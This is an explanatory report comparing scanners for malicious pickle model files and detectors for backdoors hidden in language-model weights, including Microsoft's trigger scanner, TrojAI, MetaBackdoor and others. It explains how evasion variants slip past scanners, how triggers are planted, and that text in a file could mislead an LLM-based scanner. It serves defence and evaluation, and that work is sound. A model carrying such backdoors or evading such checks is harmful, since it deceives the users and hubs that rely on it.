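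Some of the original tests were faulty. One hid its own failures, so it could pass when the scanner had missed the attack. About 25 others accepted any result worse than "likely safe". After the revisions, they pass only if Fickling gives the file one of its most serious ratings.

### Changing the type of rule

Trail of Bits, which develops a scanner itself, concluded that adding entries to a denylist will never be enough, because the list would have to name every dangerous function in nearly every Python library. Its researchers confirmed the weakness by uploading a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, where the scanners failed to detect it. They did not publish the name of the function they used.

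The company then turned existing research into a general rule for Fickling. Its team studied papers and articles on pickle attacks and worked out which capabilities make a function unsafe to import, such as running code or loading another pickle file. The team applied these criteria to the imports in 3,000 files from popular Hugging Face repositories and put the harmless imports on an allowlist.

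In the company's own test, the new version caught all the malicious files and passed 99 per cent of the safe ones. The team made the malicious files by inserting attacks into safe ones, and took the safe files from public Hugging Face repositories, which were also the source of the allowlist. The new version may therefore do worse in real use, especially by having a higher false-positive rate on unusual models.

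An allowlist needs regular updates as frameworks introduce new functions that harmless models use, but it does not need a new entry for each of PickleCloak's 133 functions. A new loading path can still bypass it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a community group maintain a public list of risky functions and unusual file structures. They also recommend that scanners examine the values passed to a function, since these may show whether its use is harmful. Hubs could also load each new model in an isolated environment and watch for suspicious file access or network activity, though this would require more computing power than reading the file.

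### Why attacks on the numbers rarely get a CVE number

The CVE list, started in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a number that companies and researchers can use. A typical record identifies the affected product and versions. This format works for a flaw in Keras or a missing rule in PickleScan, because users can check their version and install a newer one.

Unlike a software vulnerability, a backdoor in a model's weights can exist when the software that loads the model is working correctly, so there may be no faulty version to update. Klein and Nygate (2026) explain in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that the CVE Program covers vulnerabilities and has historically excluded harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. They want the programme to expand. Both write for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and would benefit from wider recognition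 of these threats.

The same distinction would probably exclude techniques for removing safeguards. Retraining a model to remove them does not exploit a fault in a particular program, and the same technique may work on many models. A CVE number would make sense only if the attack also depended on an ordinary software flaw, such as one that let an intruder replace the weights on a company's server.

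Two other public references do cover attacks on the model itself. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and includes case studies. NIST's taxonomy, mentioned earlier, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and discusses possible defences. Both give researchers common names for methods such as poisoning a model's training data.

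These references are less useful for writing an automatic check. A PickleScan advisory names the function that the scanner missed, so a developer can add it to a list and store a sample. A category such as "model poisoning", however, covers many possible triggers and changes in behaviour, so test builders still have to choose a particular attack, reproduce it on a model and decide what counts as a failure.

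Klein and Nygate call for a catalogue and identification system for AI security risks, connected to the existing CVE system. They also support the US government's 2025 *AI Action Plan*, which recommends a centre for sharing information about AI threats. An identifier for each known backdoored model would let hubs search for exact copies of its files, but it would not help them recognise the same backdoor in a model that someone had trained further, because further training changes the weights.

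## How many published attacks do file scanners catch?

Scanners catch nearly all the malicious pickle files that people have found on model hubs, but far fewer of the newer samples that researchers build to evade them. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested the same scanners on both. PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged 84 of 85 malicious models from an earlier survey of Hugging Face. Of 57 samples from the PickleCloak study, PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none.

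A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a scanner can raise its detection rate by flagging more files. Fickling flagged all 57 PickleCloak samples, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular models that the researchers treated as harmless. Three other comparisons from 2026 show that both rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

### Files that a scanner cannot judge

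In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay compared ModelScan, Fickling and a third open-source scanner, ModelAudit, on 170 pickle and PyTorch files they had made. Some were copies of the same file under different names, so the team grouped the files into 145 families and counted each family once. They built 70 families to be malicious and 65 to be harmless, giving 135 labelled families. The other ten were damaged files with no correct answer.

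| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: no verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it did so for only 67 of the 135 labelled families. The usual summary of a scanner's accuracy hides this. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious files that the scanner flags):

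F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ModelScan gets a perfect F1 score of 1 if the calculation leaves out undecided files, but a hub has to either distribute or hold back every file. If it distributes the undecided files, it catches 22 of the 70 malicious families, or 31 per cent, and the F1 score falls to 0.48. If it blocks them, using the same scanner and rules, it stops all 70 malicious families but also 20 of the 65 harmless ones.

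Adding a second scanner, ModelAudit, did not help tell malicious families from harmless ones where ModelScan was undecided. ModelAudit flagged all 48 of the undecided malicious families, but also all 20 of the undecided harmless ones.

Some of these false alarms are arguably correct warnings. The harmless files contained custom instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and an attacker can use the same kind of instruction to run code. Lan and colleagues labelled each file by what it did, whereas ModelAudit and Fickling warn about what such instructions could do. A company that bans custom instructions would want the warning, but it is a false alarm for a hub with many legitimate models that need them. The team also warns that its artificial mix of files does not show how often the scanners would be right in ordinary use.

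### Running the model and watching what it does

ModelScan, Fickling, ModelAudit and PickleScan are static scanners, which read a file without running it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* introduces ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in an isolated process. It records the model's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer.

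Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework, so ModelShield has to identify the ones the model itself caused. It marks when the framework begins to load or run the model, and extends the mark to any processes that start as a result. It then compares the marked calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Most patterns require several connected steps, such as reading a password file and then sending data to another computer. Matching doesn't depend on the name of the function that starts these steps, so an attacker gains nothing by replacing a function on a denylist with an unlisted equivalent.

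The patterns are also a kind of denylist, although they list behaviour instead of functions. To look for gaps, the developers had a language model, GPT-5.5, review the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, and the developers added a pattern for it after checking the result by hand.

They also tested ModelShield and four static scanners on 29 published evasion variants. Most came from PickleCloak, and the rest misuse legitimate features of TensorFlow:

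| Type of evasion | Variants | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less familiar functions | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Compressed Joblib files | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other loading paths | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Misuse of TensorFlow features | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29** | **9** | **14** | **18** | **19** | **29** |

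All four static scanners caught the attack in an ordinary Joblib file and missed it in all five compressed versions. Their rules already covered the attack, but the scanners failed to unpack the compressed files.

ModelShield's perfect score is partly due to the design of the test. Every pickle-based sample tried to read a private login key, which is the kind of behaviour ModelShield's patterns describe. The scoring also treated the static scanners unevenly. ModelScan warned about two of the TensorFlow attacks and ModelAudit about all four, but the developers did not count these warnings because both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models. They did count Fickling's 18 detections, even though Fickling flagged every harmless file in another of their tests.

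That other test used a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models which a different team had assembled for PickleBall, a restricted loader. ModelShield raised no false alarms, but it detected only 47 of the 84 malicious files. The developers traced the 37 misses to these causes:

- 23 files ran without doing anything that the developers consider malicious. Sixteen of them only printed a message.
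- Five needed software packages that were missing from the test computer.
- Four targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux.
- Four had faulty code or referred to missing files.
- One had the wrong label and contained no attack.

The developers argue that none of these is a classification error, because in no case did ModelShield detect a malicious pattern and let it pass. This is a reasonable defence for the 28 files that could not have done any harm. Of the other 56, ModelShield caught 47, or 84 per cent, and it caught five more once the developers installed the missing packages. The Windows files are still misses for anyone who uses Windows.

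A hub might also want to know about files that only print a message, because they show that somebody has got a model to run code of their choosing. The next version could do something worse. A static scanner can flag such a file without waiting for it to cause damage.

### Eight malicious models among 565 warnings

Malicious files make up a quarter of the PickleBall collection but a tiny fraction of a real hub. To see how the static scanners perform on ordinary uploads, the researchers behind *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* ran all four on 10,000 models from public platforms. Together the scanners flagged 565. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that eight were malicious:

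Precision = 8 ÷ 565 = 1.4 per cent

That is about 70 false alarms for every real detection, although the combined false-positive rate was only about 5.6 per cent. If each warning took ten minutes to check, a reviewer would need 94 hours to find eight models.

ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Two of the others crashed the framework before their harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it. A hub could use the static scanners first and run only the flagged files in ModelShield. ModelShield averages 18 seconds a model, so one machine could check all 565 flagged files in under three hours. But if the hub then cleared everything ModelShield passed, it would release three malicious models that the static scanners had already flagged. The developers recommend using both methods because each catches cases that the other misses.

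In a larger scan of 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelAudit detected 38 of these, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. This scan can't measure ModelShield's own accuracy, because the list contains only models it detected.

Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged only six of the 41 when ModelShield found them. Most of the 41 appear to be demonstrations, with words such as "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names. Samples uploaded to prove that they evade a scanner will lower that scanner's score.

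The developers classed two of the models as real malware. One was a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged the second model, but it and 28 others from the list were still available in September 2026.

One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, not counting download time. At that rate, one copy would take about 20 months to process the 2.96 million repositories on Hugging Face, and 20 copies would take a month. Checking only new uploads is more manageable. The test skipped files larger than 5 gigabytes, and the developers left out a few rarely used frameworks.

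### Judging how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms without running the model. Their scanner, DITTO, unpacks a file with the framework's own software, so it finds the same pickle instructions the framework would. It goes through the instructions in order, recording the risky ones instead of carrying them out. It then removes the routine steps from the record and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file does anything beyond loading a model.

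This helps with the general-purpose Python function that causes many false alarms for object-detection models. In one popular object-detection model, the record showed that the function only retrieved a standard part of the detector. DITTO passed the model, while ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged it.

The team tested the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

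| Scanner | Files read (of 1,051) | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | F1 | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 | 0.2 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 | 4.2 seconds |

PickleScan's perfect detection rate, like ModelScan's in the eBay study, counts unreadable files as detections. PickleScan could not read 7 of the 92 malicious files, so a hub that let unread files through would miss those 7.

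The benchmark was also harder on the older scanners than a random sample would have been, so DITTO's lead would probably be smaller on ordinary uploads. The team built part of the benchmark from cases where those scanners were known to fail, including the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". ModelScan flagged all 21, which made up more than half of its false alarms.

DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. A hub that used DITTO would need to rerun a stored set of test files whenever it changed the language model.

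The team examined 20 false alarms from three runs with DeepSeek. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but labelled the file malicious. An attacker might put text in a file to get the language model to label the file safe. One such attempt failed against DITTO in a preliminary test, but the team accepts that more sophisticated ones could succeed.

### Why the rankings differ

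No scanner is best in every comparison, and Fickling's results are especially inconsistent. Each cell below gives the share of malicious files the scanner missed, then the share of harmless files it flagged. The two outer columns exclude files on which the scanner gave no verdict.

| Scanner | Lan and colleagues | ModelShield's developers, using the PickleBall collection | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
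| ModelScan | 0%, 0% | 11%, 6% | 8%, 5% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | 6%, 6% | 0%, 29% |
| ModelAudit | 0%, 92% | 2%, 36% | Not tested |
| Fickling | 0%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 1%, 99.5% |

The choice of harmless files explains much of the variation in false alarms. At eBay, 50 of the 65 harmless families were the sort of custom files that cautious scanners flag. The PickleBall collection contains real models from Hugging Face, and ModelAudit flagged a much smaller share of them. Some of ModelAudit's remaining false alarms came from a rule for a published software flaw that also matched ordinary sets of weights. Adding a rule for a published flaw can therefore make a scanner worse for everyday use if nobody tests the rule on enough harmless models.

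Researchers also have to turn each scanner's output into a yes or no. Qin and colleagues probably counted PickleScan's intermediate label as a detection, while ModelShield's developers probably did not. That would explain why PickleScan missed no malicious files but raised many false alarms in Qin and colleagues' test, while it missed many malicious files but raised few false alarms in the ModelShield test.

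Fickling scored very differently in two tests that used many of the same malicious files. DITTO's benchmark has 92 malicious files, 83 of them from the PickleBall collection, and Fickling caught 82 of those 83. ModelShield reports that Fickling caught 2 of the 84 in the full collection and could not read PyTorch's archives. This suggests that the two teams prepared the files differently or ran different versions of Fickling. Anyone choosing a scanner from published scores would need to check that the researchers ran it the way it will be used.

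### What each design catches and breaks

The PickleBall collection allows a fairer comparison of designs, since several teams have used the same 336 files. The figures for the two restricted loaders come from Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, who assembled the collection:

| Tool | Design | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Harmless files stopped (of 252) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
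| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist for all models | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Running the model under observation | 47 | 0 |

Denylists are quick and interfere with few legitimate models. Of the nine attacks ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its list, three fetched further instructions only during loading, after a static scan has ended, and one got through because ModelScan stopped reading the file too early. A denylist is most useful against attackers who reuse old methods, which is why ModelScan can catch 84 of 85 malicious models from one collection but none of the 57 PickleCloak samples.

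**Allowlists** did better against the malicious files, and both restricted loaders stopped all 84. However, PyTorch's loader also rejected every model from four of the 16 libraries represented, including the text-analysis library flair and two versions of the YOLO object-detection software. It loaded every model from the other 12.

How many harmless models an allowlist rejects therefore depends on which libraries people use. The restricted loader rejected 38 per cent of the harmless models in the PickleBall collection, but only 1.8 per cent (54) of the 3,000 popular models that Pradhan and colleagues tested. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of these (15.4 per cent), at least one model needed a function that the loader does not allow. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

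Users can add functions to PyTorch's allowlist, but they have to decide which ones are safe. Like NeMo, flair turns off the restricted loader for all its models, so its users have no protection from a malicious one. An allowlist that is too strict can therefore protect fewer people than a more permissive one would.

To avoid this, PickleBall gives each library its own allowlist. It reads the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model needs, then permits only those when the user loads a file. Preparing a list takes about 14 seconds, and the developers have to repeat this only when the library changes. If a model refers to a forbidden function without using it, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues. This lets it load 17 of the 18 flair models, all of which PyTorch's loader rejects.

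PickleBall still rejected about 20 per cent of the harmless models. YOLO models account for 44 of the 51 rejected models, mainly because they refer to the same component by different names. Others needed functions from an old version of their library, or loaded a second pickle file later. PickleBall would also be difficult for a hub to use on everything it hosts. The hub would have to specify each model's library and type, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their comparison because it needed too much manual preparation for thousands of models.

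Neither kind of allowlist is a complete defence. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders in 2025. Pradhan and colleagues have since reported a case that gets past PyTorch's restricted loader.

**Running the model under observation** catches harmful behaviour however the attacker has packaged it, and ModelShield did this without blocking any harmless model in this collection. But this method misses harmful code that doesn't run during the test, such as code that waits for a particular input or a later date, or needs a different operating system.

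Observation can also produce many false positives. DynaHug, another tool that records system calls, flagged all 336 files in the collection. Its developers had trained it on text-generation models, so it treated other models' behaviour as abnormal. ModelTracer, an earlier tool with a short list of suspicious calls, raised no false alarms but caught only 44 of the 84 malicious files.

Formats that carry no code remove the need to judge pickle instructions. Safetensors is one such format and has passed independent security audits, but users still have to separately get the code that defines the model. Digregorio and colleagues point out that people may import this code from a library, download it or copy it from a web page, so they have to trust its source.

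Some data formats can describe a complete model by limiting what it may contain. ONNX, a format that works across many frameworks, builds models from a fixed set of mathematical operations. This excludes many scikit-learn models, because the conversion tools do not support them. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save a working model as plain data because all its models share one basic structure, but a user may have to supply some of the original settings separately to continue training it.

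Converting a model to a safer format also leaves the old file in place unless someone deletes it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Fewer than half of those repositories offered only pickle. Many of the others kept a pickle copy beside the safetensors version so that older software would still work. They also found altered versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 with an added pickle file containing the training settings, although the original models were all published as safetensors.

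## Can hidden backdoors in the weights be scanned for?

Scanners can find some backdoors, mainly those in which a fixed phrase sets off a fixed response. Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that detected 41 of 47 backdoored language models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. TrojAI, a US government programme, had by then spent several years testing detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen. Both efforts used mostly simple backdoors in their tests, and researchers have since described others that current scanners miss. No public account shows a hub or catalogue routinely scanning weights for hidden triggers.

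### Why file scans and ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor in the weights consists only of slightly different values among millions or billions of ordinary numbers, so a file scanner has no code to find.

Behavioral tests rarely reveal a backdoor unless the tester knows the trigger. In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples in which an odd phrase comes before the question and the model agrees with the user. The trained model still answers "Lima" without the phrase, but accepts the user's suggestion of "Quito" when the phrase comes first.

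Two numbers describe such a model:

Attack success rate = prompts with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour ÷ all prompts with the trigger

Clean accuracy = prompts without the trigger answered correctly ÷ all prompts without the trigger

In this example, the attack success rate is close to 100 per cent, while clean accuracy stays at about 88 per cent, the same as before the attack. Anyone who does not know the phrase can measure only clean accuracy, which looks normal.

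A tester also cannot try every phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take roughly a billion years. A practical scanner therefore needs some way to narrow the search.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers

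Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that implanted the backdoor more readily than harmless examples. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

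The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model tends to produce text that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. An average of 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

The scanner removes duplicates and standard formatting, then groups similar outputs. Within each group, it looks for strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs. Only the largest group goes on to the next step.

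*Ranking the candidates.* The scanner cuts the repeated text into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each one in front of a few prompts and measures three signals:

- **Attention** is how strongly the model links one part of the text to another. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately, so the rest of the prompt pays it little attention.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed response makes the model almost certain.
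- **Divergence** is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner combines these into one score for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the average entropy, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for the size of the model's vocabulary, and it falls as that answer becomes less likely. A low score suggests a trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

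The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts. For backdoors with a fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two signals 0.2 each. For backdoors that produce insecure computer code, they gave the 0.6 weight to attention instead. The scanner therefore does not require knowledge of the exact planted behaviour, but the team adjusted it to the general kind. A hub scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions of the scanner, and might need others.

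*Reaching a verdict.* The scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical formula for water, with and without each of the ten candidates. The answers should normally differ from one another. If a candidate makes them all alike, it has probably set off a backdoor. The similarity score is the average of three measures:

S = (E + J + N) ÷ 3

E is the share of pairs of answers that are identical, J is the overlap in the tokens they use, and N is the overlap in short sequences of tokens. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes S by more than 0.5. For example, if S is 0.1 normally and 0.9 with a candidate, the change is 0.8 and the scanner flags the model.

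Insecure code varies too much for this test, so the scanner instead uses CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws in programs. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with flaws.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner caught and missed

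The 47 backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (weights). The team made 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88 per cent). It also caught five of the other six, which wrote insecure code.

The team compared its scanner with two others on most of the fixed-response models:

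| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger. Its running time grows with the model's vocabulary, and it did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. The figures for BAIT are approximate at best, since 43 per cent of six is not a whole number of models. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt. It did worse, even though the researchers told it the exact response to look for.

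Microsoft's scanner missed five of the fixed-response models for two reasons. In three, the ranking step placed pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger that produced it. In the other two, the trigger was not in the group of repeated text that the scanner selected.

The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

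Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for clean models only on the similarity score, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. One of that test's five detections relied on a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger. The team regards the fragment as a working substitute for the trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

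The backdoors were also strong. Half the examples in the fixed-response training set contained the trigger, and in 40 of the 41 resulting models it worked more than 96 per cent of the time. An attacker who used fewer examples might leave less for the scanner to extract.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their models. The company has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-copies of its trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

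### TrojAI's sealed tests

Microsoft's researchers made most of the backdoored models and also built the scanner. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, split these jobs between different teams in TrojAI, a programme it started in 2020. It paid several research groups to develop detectors, while NIST and its partners produced the models and ran the tests.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 sets of models dated from June 2020 to December 2024, about one every two months. Together they contain 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. The first sets contained image classifiers. Later sets added text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

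NIST normally divided each set into three parts. It published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the second secret for the official test. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which allowed them to improve their scores by trial and error without improving the detector. NIST used the third part, also secret, to check for this.

Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran them on a machine without internet access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams never saw the test models, so they could not inspect them by hand or adjust their detectors during the test. Outside researchers could also take part, although fewer did than the organisers had hoped. Later in the programme, NIST kept old rounds open, so teams could check whether new detectors still worked on earlier backdoors.

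This made TrojAI a standing evaluation of detectors, with new attacks added regularly. It did not check the models people download, so a model hub would still have to choose a detector from the leaderboard and run it.

The main measure eventually became ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because ROC-AUC does not depend on where the tester sets the threshold for a warning, a hub cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

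### TrojAI's results on language models

In the first large language model round, in April 2024, four teams achieved a ROC-AUC of 1 on the sealed test. One of their detectors, BAIT, tries each token as the possible start of a planted response and looks for one that the model continues with unusual certainty whatever the prompt. After NIST revised the round, BAIT scored 1 again on its first attempt, without adjustment.

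However, the sealed test had only 12 models, and the backdoors were easy to expose. Each linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and a model given the first word of the phrase would often complete it. NIST had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

Test staff later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models from the same round whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee a good score on weak ones. An attacker may prefer a weak backdoor if many people will use the model and the trigger needs to work only occasionally.

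For the next language model round, in October 2024, NIST made the planted behaviour less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response changed with the question. One model answered the user correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the topic. It could write advertisements that were not in its training data, so a detector could not rely on finding one repeated sentence. The final report lists 17 rounds in which methods that reconstruct triggers or responses did acceptably well. The list includes the April round but not the October round.

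Teams across the programme relied mainly on two approaches. One reconstructs the trigger or the response, as Microsoft's scanner and BAIT do. The other looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, which is faster but became less reliable as models grew. This second approach works better when the tester also has the original model that the suspect one was trained from, because the tester can then compare the two sets of weights directly. Such comparisons could suit model hubs, where many uploads are altered versions of well-known models.

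Detectors developed for one round often did poorly on another. They were sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained, and teams had to redo much of their work when they moved from images to text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a warning about it is partly right. But the warning does not show that anyone tampered with the model, and a hub would need to respond differently to sabotage than to a training flaw.

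### Repairing a model that fails

A developer may want to repair a valuable model instead of discarding it. TrojAI tested this separately, using a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success rate before − attack success rate after) ÷ attack success rate before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that removes the backdoor completely and leaves the model's general ability unchanged scores 1. A repair that halves the attack success rate and lowers accuracy by a tenth scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The best entry on a leaderboard from the 2024 language model round scored 0.52, and one with the same name as NIST's example software scored 0.45.

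Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. Ordinary safety training may not help either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately provocative prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. For now, a hub that finds a backdoor would do better to withdraw the model than to offer a repaired copy as safe.

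### How often public benchmarks add new attacks

TrojAI has ended, and its list of datasets stops in December 2024. Its organisers name several areas it did not cover, including larger language models, models trained to reason at length, and AI agents. Its published models remain useful for testing detectors, but they cannot include techniques that appeared later.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a public benchmark that covers four ways of planting or activating a backdoor in a language model: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, manipulating the model's internal signals, and hijacking its step-by-step reasoning. It also includes seven defences, so researchers can compare them on the same attacks. The benchmark won first prize in a competition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Its developers designed it for others to extend, but it is unclear how often anyone adds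 a new attack.

Competitions usually set one collection of problems per event. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 had a track for language models, and BAIT's developers later reused its target sentences in their own tests. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, used a single image classifier with 16 backdoors, four of them secret. Entrants had to produce pictures of the triggers clear enough for people to recognise. In one entry's pictures, 92 per cent of those surveyed recognised the clownfish trigger, but only 3 per cent recognised the apple.

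These events give researchers a common test, but a detector that does well in one has been tried only on the attacks the organisers chose that year. Unlike TrojAI, neither competition had a regular supply of new backdoored models.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Some newer backdoors are triggered by a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or by further training of the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work on both kinds. A scanner that looks for one repeated phrase is poorly suited to finding either.

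In May 2026, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, described a backdoor that responds to the position of words in the input, for example to its overall length, instead of to what the words say. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft. They tested three existing defences:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Tries to reconstruct the planted response | Missed the backdoor |
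| ONION | Removes unusual words from the input | Attack still worked at least 90 per cent of the time |
| STRIP | Mixes the input with other text and checks whether the answer changes | Gave a clear signal only when the added text happened to set off the backdoor |

BAIT did not flag the clean models either, so its only error here was a missed detection. ONION and STRIP examine inputs while a model is in use, so they would not help a hub decide whether to host it.

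Wen and colleagues did not test their backdoor against the scanner that Microsoft had published three months earlier, and there appears to be no public result from such a test. The scanner would probably miss the backdoor, because it searches for recurring text and this trigger does not depend on any particular text. The researchers stress that the backdoor can be detected. A tester who knows about it can give the model similar inputs of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Existing tools miss it because nobody designed them to check for it.

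Two later studies tested Microsoft's approach on other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a trigger defined by topic and tone, which was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 samples from the model to check whether the trigger would appear in its output, as the scanner's first step assumes. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. They did not run the rest of the scanner, but its later steps would have been very unlikely to recover the trigger from that one sample.

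*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner recovered no trigger from any of the models tested, because the weights held only part of the backdoor.

Other researchers are looking for methods that do not depend on repeated text. Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the team that developed DITTO) tried to identify triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools started from a known harmful action and searched inside the model for the circumstances that would cause it. This worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

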